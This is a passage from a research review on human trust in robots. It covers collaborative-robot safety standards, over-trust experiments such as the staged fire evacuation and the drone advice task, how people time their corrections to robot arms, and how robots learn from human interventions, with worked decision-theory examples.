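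Growing comfortable with a robot does not reduce the harm from a collision, and comfort is a poor guide to physical risk in other ways. Oechsner and colleagues' participants accepted a robot moving a knife almost as fast as a sponge. Several said that the open, empty gripper looked as if it might choke them, but participants did not choose significantly different settings for it than for harmless objects. Onlookers also cannot see how heavy an arm is. Lopez and colleagues cite work on lightweight arms whose collisions carry only a 5% probability of serious injury at 2 metres a second, well above the speeds that caused anxiety in the experiments. A strong arm may crush a hand against a counter even when it moves too slowly to alarm anyone.

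### What the safety standards limit

In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, adding rules for shared workspaces from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066. These rules allow a robot to move near people in two main ways.

Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough away to stop before contact. Leaving out allowances for sensor error and for how far someone can reach in before the sensors notice, the minimum distance is

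$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + B$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot, usually assumed to be 1.6 metres a second, and $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person. $T_r$ is the system's reaction time, $T_s$ the time the robot takes to stop and $B$ its braking distance. Suppose the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The arm then needs 0.40 metres of separation at 0.5 metres a second, and 1.40 metres at 2 metres a second. The fast arm began its move half a metre from the man's wrist, which this rule would not have allowed.

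Power and force limiting permits contact but restricts how hard it can be, with different limits for different parts of the body. In a simple model of a collision, the peak force is

$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k}$$

where $v$ is the relative speed, $k$ the stiffness of the body part and $\mu$ the combined effective mass of robot and body part. Doubling the speed doubles the force, so a lighter arm may move faster within the same limit. Pagliarani and colleagues note that sharp tools and clamping need separate criteria. The man at the counter would therefore get little protection from a force limit for blunt contact if the arm were carrying his knife.

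Both methods concern contact, and neither requires the motion to be predictable or to avoid making people flinch. They can also make a trained robot more abrupt. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a safety filter that acts only at the boundary may intervene suddenly when the planner keeps proposing unsafe motion. A policy trained for speed without the filter could keep proposing such motion once the filter is added, so the person beside the robot would see fast reaches that end in hard stops. Training with the limits in place should reduce this, because the policy would lose reward for every stop.

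Stops also reduce working time. Pereira, Gerstner and Althoff (2023) note that engineers often replace a robot's cage with a fixed zone and stop the robot whenever anything enters it. They tested an alternative that guarantees the robot will not collide with anyone while keeping it moving along its path for as long as possible. In a trial over three separate days, this method was more efficient than the fixed zones.

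Outside the factory, the rules depend more on the type of robot. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks in workplaces such as warehouses. ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants in the home, and safe speeds under it depend heavily on the manufacturer's risk assessment. An arm bolted to a bench can cut its power in an emergency, but a walking humanoid that does the same may fall on someone. In 2025, ISO was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively, but it covers only industrial use and would not apply to a humanoid in a kitchen or a shop.

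## Do people over-trust robots that move competently?

A robot arm can stay within every limit on speed and force and still drop a wine glass. Someone deciding whether to let it fetch one should consider how often it succeeds with wine glasses and how much a breakage would matter to them.

### When relying on a robot pays off

Suppose he gains $b$ if the robot succeeds and loses $c$ if it fails, and fetching the glass himself counts as zero. If the robot succeeds with probability $p$, relying on it is worth $pb - (1-p)c$ on average, so he should rely on it when

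$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

Suppose a robot saves someone a trip by carrying a wine glass. If the saved trip is worth 1 point and a broken glass means a loss of 9, using the robot is worthwhile only if it is more than 90% reliable. A person who believes it is 95% reliable will use it and expect to gain 0.5 points each time. If it is only 80% reliable with wine glasses, he loses 1 point each time on average. The same false belief does no harm with a plastic tumbler, because a drop loses only 1 point and the robot needs to be only more than 50% reliable.

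He can also trust the robot too little. If he thinks a 95% reliable robot is only 80% reliable, he fetches every wine glass himself and misses out on a gain of 0.5 each time. *The Development of Overtrust* treats both too much trust and too little as serious problems.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, describe two ways to over-trust a robot's recommendation. People can underestimate the chance that it is wrong, or the harm if it is. In the rule above, their $p$ is too high or their $c$ is too low. The man may know exactly how often the arm drops things and still rely on it too much, because he has not thought about broken glass landing in the food.

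### The staged fire

The best-known evidence of over-trust comes from *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), an experiment in which people followed a guide robot to a meeting room before a staged fire. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher steered it. With some participants, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before going to the meeting room. Once participants were in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit and pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in by.

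All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. That half was only 13 people, however. If a fifth of the public would refuse to follow a robot that had already failed them, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 13 would follow it.

The researchers also tried worse failures on a few more people. Several saw the robot stop on the way to the meeting room and heard an experimenter say it had broken down, yet they also followed it during the fire. For six others, the robot then pointed to a dark room with furniture in the doorway. The technology site Gizmodo reports that two of them squeezed past a couch and went in, two stood beside the robot until the researchers came for them, and two left by the emergency exit. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

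People may have followed the robot for reasons other than trust in its navigation. Some may have been polite, or done what they thought the researchers wanted. Others may have guessed that the fire was staged. Someone who thinks there is no fire loses only a minute or two by taking a wrong turn, so even a poor guide is worth following. The smoke was also in the hallway they had come through, which made the familiar way out less attractive. The robot's appearance probably mattered as well. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) note in *Piggybacking Robots* that several participants cited its sign, which lit up during the evacuation.

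Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, add that the researchers asked participants whether their decision to follow showed that they trusted the robot, which may have prompted them to agree. In one of their own studies, they asked 50 people whether they would comply with three requests from an unfamiliar robot, and why. If a fire alarm were sounding, 94% said they would follow it, but only 26% said they would hand over an ID and 32% that they would unplug another robot's internet cable. One person explained that "my only option is to follow". Weerawardhana and colleagues conclude that compliance does not imply trust when people feel they have no choice. But the answers were hypothetical, and nobody had seen the robot fail, so they are less help in explaining why people follow a robot that has just got lost than why they follow an unfamiliar one.

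People also comply with robots when they don't know that anyone is studying them, so the laboratory setting can't fully explain their compliance. Booth and colleagues placed a remotely controlled robot outside locked student residences at Harvard, where it asked passers-by to let it in. Three of 16 people who were alone let it in, but 10 of 14 groups did. When the robot carried a box of cookies and the name of an invented delivery company, 16 of 21 lone people let it in. Eight lone people mentioned that it might be a bomb or another threat, but seven of them still helped it. Some people may have been kind or curious, but the effect of the cookies shows that people infer a lot from a robot's apparent job.

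Holbrook and colleagues designed a virtual-reality emergency to rule out the possibility that people follow a robot because they think the experiment requires it. Participants first explore a building freely and learn that they may leave by any exit. In a second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors. A gunman then attacks, and the robot recommends hiding before finally leading the way towards the danger. According to UC Merced, where Holbrook works, over half the participants in one of his team's simulations delayed evacuating because a robot told them to stay. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* raises the related worry that people might wait for a robot to appear before they start to leave.

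### Changing an answer on random advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied people who could not tell whether a robot was right, whereas the robot's error in the staged fire was visible. In a simulation, 135 students each played a drone operator. They saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed, they answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed at random, half the time.

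When the robot disagreed, the students changed their answer 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their final answers after a disagreement were right only 53.8% of the time. In an online version, 423 participants changed 67.3% of their answers when the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

Changing an answer makes sense only if the robot is more likely to be right than the person. The online participants evidently thought it was, rating its ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. In both experiments, people who considered the robot more intelligent deferred to it more often. Nguyen (2025), in *When Robots Err*, gave a similar explanation for why people in an experiment at a company deferred to a faulty robot: they judged themselves less able than the robot.

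Participants in the drone task over-trusted the robot by any definition, but they had little chance to realise it. The robot said at the start that it could make mistakes, but nobody told participants which answers were correct, and they were only about 55% confident in their first answers. The experiment therefore mainly measures how much ability people attribute to an untested machine on a visual task that seems suited to machines.

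### What a mistake costs the robot

People do lose trust when they can see that a robot has failed. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes an experiment in which people went through two virtual mazes on their own computers and chose before each one whether to use a guide robot. The robot went straight to the exit, took a long detour, or led them to a corner with no exit and stopped. In one version, people lost some of a one-dollar bonus if they were slow. In the other, the researchers asked them to act as they would in a real emergency with 60 seconds to get out.

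The table covers people who used the robot in the first maze and shows what they did and said in the second.

| | After the robot went straight to the exit | After the robot failed |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus version: used it again | 83% | 70% |
| Bonus version: said they trusted it | 80% | 40% |
| Emergency version: used it again | 97% | 50% |
| Emergency version: said they trusted it | 90% | 35% |

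People's trust fell about as much when the robot took a detour as when it never reached the exit. The figures exclude the wariest people, because 15% in the bonus version and 30% in the emergency version refused the robot from the start.

In the bonus version, many people used a robot that they said they did not trust. This can be sensible. If managing without the robot is worth $u$ instead of zero, the threshold becomes

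$$p > \frac{c+u}{b+c}$$

The researchers had told people they would typically earn the full bonus with a good robot, nothing with a bad one, and half without a robot. With $b = 1$, $c = 0$ and $u = 0.5$, a robot is worth using if it succeeds more than half the time. Suppose someone starts out as confident as if they had seen the robot succeed on four trips out of five. After one failure, that becomes four out of six, or 67%, which is still above this threshold but far below the one for the wine glass.

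It is not obvious why half the people abandoned the robot in the virtual emergency while everyone followed it in the staged fire. In the maze experiment, people said whether they trusted the robot shortly before they chose again, which may have made them reconsider. In the staged fire, the robot stood in front of people and pointed while an alarm sounded.

In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) varied both a robot's errors and its expressiveness. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the procedure. Fifty men talked face to face with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. With half of them, it made eye contact, gestured, nodded and made small sounds of agreement. With the others, it said the same things but stayed still. The robot made no errors in the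 first two sessions, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and argued illogically. In each session, the men chose survival items for a desert island and ranked paintings, and the researchers counted how often the men changed a decision to match the robot's suggestion.

Once the errors began, the robot's influence on these decisions fell by more than half. The errors did more damage when the robot was expressive, though accounts differ on how. Drexel University reports that the men's stated trust fell with both versions, but that this fall affected their decisions only with the expressive one. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust itself fell faster and further with the expressive robot. Because the errors came in the last session, tiredness or boredom could have contributed. A check that varied the order gave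 only small support for the pattern linking hormones, expressiveness and trust.

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments with the opposite result, in which trust fell more steeply after failures by machine-like agents than by humanlike ones, possibly because people expect machines not to make mistakes. Pepper's errors were rude as well as wrong, which may be why they reduced trust in the more sociable version.

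In Kox and colleagues' experiment, a virtual human or robot partner led participants through a simulated military mission and ran into a hazard. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Admitting the failure to detect the threat restored people's belief in the partner's ability, goodwill and integrity, while the other explanation restored only their belief in its ability. The results were the same for human and robot partners.

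This matters for reward-trained robots because some of their failures result from a similar trade-off. If engineers let an arm drop things slightly more often so that it can reach faster, and it then breaks a glass, the honest explanation is that they put speed first when training it. The man may then think the arm skilful but doubt that the engineers share his priorities. This is an inference from a computer game in which the partner gave its own reasons.

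### Taking advice and standing within reach

The evacuation and drone experiments tested whether people follow a robot's advice, not whether they trust its movements. Bad advice does harm only if the person acts on it, but the man beside the arm relies on the arm's movements just by continuing to chop onions. To stop relying on them, he has to notice a problem and react, perhaps within a second. Robinette and colleagues make a related distinction between an operator, who can interrupt a robot, and an evacuee, who can only choose whether to follow it.

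The required abilities differ too. A guide robot has to locate the exit, whereas a robot arm has to control its grip and keep its elbow away from people. Someone may follow a robot's advice about a recipe but still keep their fingers away from its gripper.

People also get better feedback on movement. The drone operators never learned whether the robot had been right, but anyone can see a dropped glass. A robot that is 80% reliable has only about a 1% chance of fetching 20 wine glasses without a drop, so its owner would soon learn that it makes mistakes. One that is 95% reliable has a 36% chance, so its owner could easily come to think it never fails. Neither calculation helps an owner whose robot has so far fetched only tumblers, because success with tumblers doesn't show how reliably it handles wine glasses.

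*Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) comes closer to this kind of trust, because its 18 participants judged physically assistive robots, including one that fed people. Errors were more likely to affect the trust ratings of younger adults, while those of older adults did not change significantly. With so few participants, the study could have missed a real change among the older adults. If the difference is real, younger and older members of a family could watch the same robot make a mistake and disagree about whether to keep using it.

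### Does fluent movement look like skill?

People may also trust a robot more because it moves quickly, smoothly or clearly, even if it is no more reliable. Weerawardhana and colleagues showed 46 people videos of two robots that approached and gave instructions. In interviews, participants said they would be more willing to comply with a robot that moved smoothly, neither too fast nor too slow, because this suggested that "the robot knows what it is doing". In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024), participants often linked the robots' performance to their speed, and sometimes chose which robot to call on that basis.

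Two people in the virtual emergency used the detouring robot again, explaining that it moved quickly and was therefore trustworthy. It needed about 90 seconds to find the exit, but the round ended after 60. Two comments are weak evidence, but they show that a robot's speed can impress people even after it has failed to get them out in time. In pilot tests for the same study, some people followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the exit was. Others watched it drive into a wall repeatedly without realising that it had failed.

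Other evidence suggests a weaker effect. The 21 people who judged handwriting by Kenan and colleagues' robot arm also rated several statements about humanlike motion. They agreed least with the one about trust, at 3.24 out of 5, and most with the one about preferring such motion, at 3.76. Campagna and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people trusted a robot more when they moved in step with it, though this may be because people coordinate better with a robot they already trust. In Campagna and colleagues' own pouring experiment, people did not consistently trust the robot more when it moved more smoothly.

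An experiment could separate the effects of motion and reliability by changing how the robot moves while keeping its reliability fixed. The online drone task did this for gestures and facial expressions. Participants changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with the gesturing humanoid and 68.9% with a boxy machine that spoke the same words, so the humanoid's body and gestures added no measurable influence. The experiment with Pepper also varied expressive behaviour and errors separately, and errors did more harm when the robot was expressive.

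Both experiments concern gestures during conversation. No experiment seems to have measured trust while varying the speed, smoothness or legibility of a robot's reach separately from its reliability. The nearest is *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, which varies competence and legibility but measures how people correct the robot. It is therefore still unknown whether fast, smooth motion makes people over-trust a robot arm.

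There is a good reason to suspect that it does, because smooth, quick movement usually indicates practice in people. Suppose half of all kitchen robots are 95% reliable and the other half 80%. A buyer who cannot tell them apart should expect 87.5%, which is below the threshold of 0.9 for wine glasses. Now suppose he believes that 90% of the better robots move smoothly, but only 30% of the worse ones. When he sees a smooth reach, he should raise the chance that he has a better robot to

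$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = 0.75$$

His estimate of its reliability then rises to about 91%, and he lets it fetch the glass. If both kinds of robot in fact move equally smoothly, the reach was no evidence of reliability, and his estimate should have stayed at 87.5%.

How well a robot's speed indicates its reliability depends on how it was trained. When Amin and colleagues trained robots through practice, success and speed often rose together, so a buyer who preferred the faster robot would often have been right. But Lee and colleagues' cup-stacking robot became almost twice as fast without becoming more reliable. A penalty on jerky commands can likewise smooth a robot's movements without improving its grip. The arm in the kitchen might reach for its first wine glass as fluently as for its hundredth tumbler, so the man would see no hesitation suggesting that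 wine glasses are harder for it.

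## Do people step in at the wrong moments?

When the robot arm reaches for its first wine glass, the man at the counter can stop it or let it continue, and either choice may be wrong.

| | The robot would have failed | The robot would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The person steps in | Needed correction | Unnecessary correction |
| The person does nothing | Missed correction | Rightly left alone |

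Unnecessary corrections are harder to recognise than missed ones. The glass breaks after a missed correction, but once he has stopped the arm, nobody can see what it would have done. Researchers therefore script the robot's movements so that they know how each attempt would have ended. The table is also based only on whether the task would have succeeded. If he stops an arm that would have delivered the glass but passed too close to his face, the correction counts as unnecessary even though he had a good reason for it.

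Some unnecessary corrections are also worth making. If he loses $k$ by stepping in and $L$ from a failure, he should step in whenever he thinks the probability of failure is above $k/L$. With a loss of 1 for stepping in and 10 for a broken glass, the threshold is 10%. If he stops the arm whenever failure is just over 10% likely, almost nine in ten of those corrections will be unnecessary, but he will still be better off on average than if he had let the arm continue.

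### Supervising a weak robot and a strong one

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, researchers at Yale University counted both kinds of error. Sixty people each supervised 64 attempts by a robot arm to put a coloured shape into the hole of the same colour. They could take hold of the arm and guide it at any time. The researchers scripted the arm to succeed in 25% of attempts for half of the people and in 75% for the other half. In half of the failures, the arm went to a hole of the wrong colour. In the rest, it put the shape down near the right hole but not in it.

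The arm moved in one of three styles: predictable, legible or illegible. In the illegible style, it first headed for holes it was not going to use. Each combination of style and success rate had ten participants. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that its successes would earn them extra money. In fact, the movements were fixed in advance, and everyone received the full amount.

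The researchers expected over-trust, predicting that people would miss more of the strong robot's failures and make more unnecessary corrections to the weak robot. Their published rates show the opposite, and both differences are statistically significant.

| | Weak robot (25% success) | Strong robot (75% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed corrections, as a share of failures | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Unnecessary corrections, as a share of successes | 2.0% | 9.8% |
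| Missed corrections per 100 attempts | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Unnecessary corrections per 100 attempts | 0.5 | 7.4 |

The counts differ more than the rates because the weak robot fails 75 times in 100 attempts and the strong one only 25. The style of motion had no significant effect on how accurately people judged when to step in.

People also corrected the strong robot earlier. When they stepped in, it had on average 14% of its path left with predictable motion and 16% with legible motion. The weak robot had 5% and 4% left. The researchers suggest that people come to expect a lot of a robot that usually succeeds and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a weak robot the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail.

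### The published rates do not match the counts

The rates in the table conflict with other figures in the same paper. For the weak robot, they imply about 1,287 corrections in 1,920 attempts, but an appendix lists 1,411. For the strong robot, they imply about 608, but the appendix lists 539. The paper also gives a "false omission rate", the share of uncorrected attempts that were failures, of 4.1% for the weak robot and 7.1% for the strong one. The rates in the table imply about 26% and 1%.

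Swapped labels would explain nearly all of this. The counts fit well if the paper swapped the missed correction rate with the false omission rate, and the unnecessary correction rate with the share of corrections that were unnecessary. People would then have missed 4.1% of the weak robot's failures and 7.1% of the strong robot's, a difference in the direction the researchers had predicted. They would have needlessly corrected about 6% of each robot's successes. The difference in missed corrections would also be short-lived, because it is no longer significant without the first eight attempts.

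This is an inference from the published tables, not a correction by the researchers. Until someone checks the original data, the study cannot show whether people miss more failures by a weak robot or a strong one. The finding that people corrected the strong robot earlier does not depend on the labels.

### High expectations or a sensible guess?

Even if people did miss more of the strong robot's failures, that would not show that they over-trusted it. Suppose a movement looks the same whether it is about to succeed or fail. A supervisor who knows both robots' records should step in with the weak robot, which fails 75% of the time, and leave the strong one alone. Even with calibrated trust in both, the supervisor will miss the strong robot's failures and step in needlessly when the weak one would have succeeded.

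If the published rates are right after all, something must outweigh this effect. High expectations could. Tiredness is another possible explanation, since the weak robot needed 48 corrections by hand and the strong one only 16. But tiredness would make participants miss more corrections in the second half of the session, and they missed more in the first.

People corrected the strong robot earlier, which fits the idea that they had high expectations of it, but the mix of corrections could also explain the difference. The averages combine needed and unnecessary corrections, and on either reading of the labels, the strong robot received a larger share of unnecessary ones. If people tend to make those early, before the arm's goal is clear, the average correction would come earlier even if nobody had become stricter. The statistical test also treated every correction as independent, although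 each person made many.

People who expect too little of a robot can also step in unnecessarily. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), people cleared a table with a robot that could handle everything on it: three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot earned 3 points for moving the glass and lost 9 for breaking it, and a person who stepped in scored nothing. Stopping the robot made sense only for someone who thought it had less than a 75% chance of moving the glass safely. Some people who did not know the robot stopped it because they feared the glass would break. In tests with 201 people online and 20 people beside a real arm, participants stepped in significantly less often when the robot started with the bottles and left the glass until it had gained their trust.

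These two accounts lead to opposite advice about deliberate mistakes. Chen and colleagues also studied a robot that is likely to drop the glass. Their planner sometimes makes it fail with a bottle on purpose, so that a person who trusts it too much will step in when it reaches for the glass. The Yale researchers suggest that a strong robot might make occasional harmless mistakes so that people step in less. Both could be right, for example if a first mistake alarms people but a long record of small ones makes them lenient. But the Yale suggestion is based on the high rate at which people corrected the strong robot unnecessarily, and that rate may be a labelling error.

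### Stopping a robot that was about to turn

The robots in these two experiments differed in how often they succeeded or in which object they took first. The closest evidence on efficient movement comes from *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018). Twelve people watched simulated vehicles cross a screen with ten obstacles. A vehicle detected and avoided an obstacle 80% of the time. Otherwise it crashed, unless the person removed the obstacle first. People lost half as many points for removing an obstacle as for a crash, so removing one was worthwhile only if a crash was more likely than not.

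Each person supervised three teams of vehicles. One team turned away from an obstacle only at the last moment it could still avoid it. Another turned where that supervisor would expect it to, which the researchers had estimated by having the supervisor mark when they would step in. The third team treated every obstacle as twice its real size and kept well away from it.

| When the vehicles turned | Unnecessary removals per trial |
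|---|---|
| At the last safe moment | 12.54 |
| Where the supervisor expected | 7.31 |
| Early, with a wide berth | 4.68 |

The last-moment team caused significantly more unnecessary removals than either of the other two teams, which did not differ significantly from each other. In the earlier round, people chose to step in 440 times, and in 397 of those cases the vehicle still had room to turn away safely.

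Bayes' rule shows how a careful supervisor can make this mistake. A vehicle is heading for an obstacle and has not turned yet. The supervisor believes that 95% of vehicles that have noticed an obstacle would have turned by this point. The probability that this one has not noticed is then

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = 0.83$$

and removing the obstacle is the right decision. But suppose these vehicles turn so late that only 10% of those that have noticed an obstacle would have turned by now. The probability is then

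$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.9} = 0.22$$

and the supervisor should wait. The evidence and the reasoning are the same in both cases, and only the belief about how the vehicle moves has changed. An arm trained for speed could cause the same error by braking late in front of a hand, because it would look like an arm that had not noticed the hand.

That last step is an inference, since the vehicles were shapes on a screen and the researchers derived their turns from equations instead of training the vehicles on a reward. The experiment also suggests that a robot does not need a model of each supervisor, because keeping further away worked at least as well. However, keeping further away made most paths longer, and a reward that penalises time would discourage it. Reducing the unnecessary removals did not significantly increase people's trust.

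### Waiting for a sign of trouble

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a robot arm that really was learning three tasks from a reward, though only in simulation. The researchers had trained a separate policy for each task, which let them calculate $V^*(s)$, the future reward that a good policy could expect from situation $s$. People tended to step in after $V^*$ had levelled off or fallen for a while. The quality of the robot's action at a single moment hardly distinguished the times when people stepped in from the times when they did not. The researchers modelled these interventions by comparing the current $V^*$ with its value $k$ steps earlier. If $V^*$ has risen by less than a threshold $\delta$, the least progress the person accepts, the person steps in with probability $\alpha$. Otherwise, they step in with a lower probability $\beta$.

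If people wait for progress to stall before stepping in, a robot that fails without stalling first gives them no warning. The Ethernet robot, which stopped hesitating once it had trained on a reward, may be such a case. People may also step in when nothing is wrong. They cannot see $V^*$ and have to judge progress by eye, so an arm that swings away from the glass so that a slow joint moves less may seem to be making no progress when it is on its fastest route. Neither prediction has been tested on a fast physical robot.

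Experience also affects how long people wait before stepping in. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people recordings of a simulated vehicle exploring tunnels until it got stuck, and let them step in once per run. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the people who knew more about robots. Most people who buy a household robot will start as novices, so they may interrupt it often at first. Waiting did little harm in the tunnels because a stuck vehicle stays where it is, but if a household robot is losing its grip on a glass, waiting could let the glass fall.

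### When clearer motion lets people let go

Legible motion made no significant difference to the accuracy of people's corrections in the Yale study, but it did change what people did in *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026). In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot with a joystick while the robot infers the target and helps. The arm follows a blend of the two commands,

$$a = \beta\,a_H + (1-\beta)\,a_R$$

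where $a_H$ is the person's command, $a_R$ the robot's, and $\beta$ the person's share of control. That share shrinks as the robot grows more confident about the target and gets closer to it. If the person lets go of the joystick, the robot carries on alone. The person can make errors much like those of a supervisor, by continuing to steer when the robot has the right target or by letting go when it has the wrong one.

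Fifteen people used a six-jointed arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 centimetres apart. With standard help, the arm headed straight for the box it had inferred. With legible help, it chose the movement $a$ that maximised

$$\lambda\left[\log \pi(a \mid \theta^*) - \log \max_{\theta \neq \theta^*} \pi(a \mid \theta)\right] + Q(a)$$

where $\theta^*$ is the inferred box, $\pi(a \mid \theta)$ is how likely a person aiming for box $\theta$ would be to make that movement, $Q$ is higher the closer the movement brings the arm to the inferred box, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of clarity. The bracket is large when the movement would make little sense for the other box.

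Legible help reduced people's control effort, measured as average joystick input, by 27%, from 19.96 to 14.50. Reaching the box took 12% longer, at 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. A longer trial can lower the average by itself, but total input (the average multiplied by the time) still fell by about 18%. The researchers conclude that people recognised sooner that the robot had understood them and handed over control earlier. This is an interpretation, because they measured effort and not the moment of handover. A simulation with 20 other people supports it. When the researchers paused each trial halfway, people could name the robot's inferred target in 54% of trials with standard help, which is close to guessing, and in 96% and 99% with two strengths of legible help.

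The two studies are compatible because they asked people to judge different things. The joystick users only needed to know which box the arm was heading for, and legible motion is designed to show that. The Yale participants had to judge whether the arm would succeed. In half of the failures it was heading for a spot near the right hole, and exaggerating the approach does little to distinguish a near miss from a success.

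The Yale participants also had plenty of time. On average they stepped in 13 to 15 seconds into the movement, when the arm had nearly reached its goal and the goal was fairly clear in any style of motion. Knowing the goal earlier would not have changed whether they caught the mistake. With a joystick, each second of doubt means another second of steering, so making the goal clear early reduces the effort. The Yale study may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit of legibility, with only ten people for each combination.

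Both robots were slow, and the joystick-controlled arm moved at no more than 5 centimetres a second. If an arm covered the Yale path in two seconds at an even speed, someone who waited until 5% of the path was left would have 0.1 seconds to act, which is shorter than a human reaction time. Stepping in with 15% left would allow 0.3 seconds, which is barely longer than a reaction time. On a fast robot, many of the corrections that succeeded at Yale would come too late, and knowing the goal early could matter much more.

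Legible help also carries a risk that the researchers did not test. If the robot predicts the wrong box with high confidence, its motion will show the mistake clearly, but it will also take more control. At the lowest setting, the person's command makes up only a fifth of the blend, so the person would struggle to correct the mistake even after noticing it.

### What a robot learns from a wrong correction

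Many robots learn from the people who supervise them, so a correction at the wrong moment can affect how the robot moves from then on. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, state a common assumption, that when people choose not to intervene, the robot's actions were good enough. Their model of the decision shows why silence can mean other things:

$$P(\text{step in} \mid s, a) = \Phi\big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}[Q(s,a')] - c\big)$$

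Here $a$ is what the person would do in situation $s$, $\hat\pi$ is what they expect the robot to do, $Q$ is the value of an action, $c$ is the effort of stepping in, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. With $c = 1$, a person who expects the robot to do as well as they would steps in 16% of the time. If an odd movement makes them expect an outcome 2 units worse, they step in 84% of the time, even if the robot would have succeeded, because the formula does not include the robot's actual action. A high $c$ makes people step in less often, so someone holding a knife and an onion may let a bad reach pass. Korkmaz and Bıyık's method estimates the person's expectations during training, so it can allow for some of these effects, which simpler methods cannot do.

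The following invented example compares two ways of reaching for a glass, each tried 100 times. The efficient path looks strange but usually works, while the familiar path looks fine until the grip slips at the end.

| | Efficient path | Familiar path |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that would succeed | 95 | 85 |
| Attempts that would fail | 5 | 15 |
| Successes the person corrects | 30 | 1 |
| Failures the person corrects | 4 | 6 |
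| Average score at −1 per correction | −0.34 | −0.07 |
| Failures left uncorrected | 1 | 9 |

Teegavarapu and colleagues describe a method called RLIF that, roughly like the scoring in this table, penalises the robot for whatever it was doing just before a person stepped in. A robot that learned only from these penalties would choose the familiar path, even though that path fails three times as often. If the robot also treated no intervention as approval, it would copy nine failures as good examples.

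The person may still have been right to object to the efficient path if it startled them 30 times. But the penalty is the same whether they thought the glass would fall or disliked an elbow near their face, so a robot that cannot distinguish these reasons may change its grip when it should have changed its route.

How far people's silence can be trusted depends on how often the robot fails. The Yale researchers advise treating silence as weaker evidence of approval when the robot is strong, but their figures suggest the opposite. By the published rates, about 26% of the weak robot's attempts that people left alone were failures, compared with 1% of the strong robot's. If the labels were swapped, the shares are about 11% and 3%, so silence is still less reliable with the weak robot.

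Recording whether each attempt succeeded removes much of the problem of treating an action as good merely because nobody interrupted it. Amin and colleagues do this for robots that fold laundry and make espresso, but they still label every human correction as a good action. They call this reasonable if experts always correct well, while acknowledging that even experts cannot guarantee consistent corrections. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) describes a humanoid robot for shops whose training also labels every correction as good, whatever its estimated value. If someone needlessly interrupts an efficient reach, both systems learn the person's replacement movement as an improvement.

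Teegavarapu and colleagues found that their participants' corrections were worse than both a trained policy's actions and full demonstrations by people. The robots also tended to settle on different solutions from their supervisors, for instance by grasping an object from the other side. The researchers' method therefore uses corrections mainly as hints about what to try. It adds a bonus to corrected actions. The bonus loses influence as people step in less often, so the task reward increasingly determines what the robot does. The method raised success rates by 10 to 50 percentage points over earlier methods and needed about 30% less human effort.

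Treating needless corrections as noise is right for a robot working alone, but it is a problem when the robot works beside a person. If the man keeps stopping the arm because its route alarms him, and the task reward covers only the glass, the robot will gradually learn to ignore his corrections and keep the route.

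## What do self-driving cars show about being misread?

A person supervising a robot arm can stop it, but someone driving behind an automated car can only guess what it will do and brake in time. These drivers are the largest group of people who share space with machines that move slightly differently from people. By June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271 million miles on public roads with nobody at the wheel, among road users who had not agreed to take part in a test.

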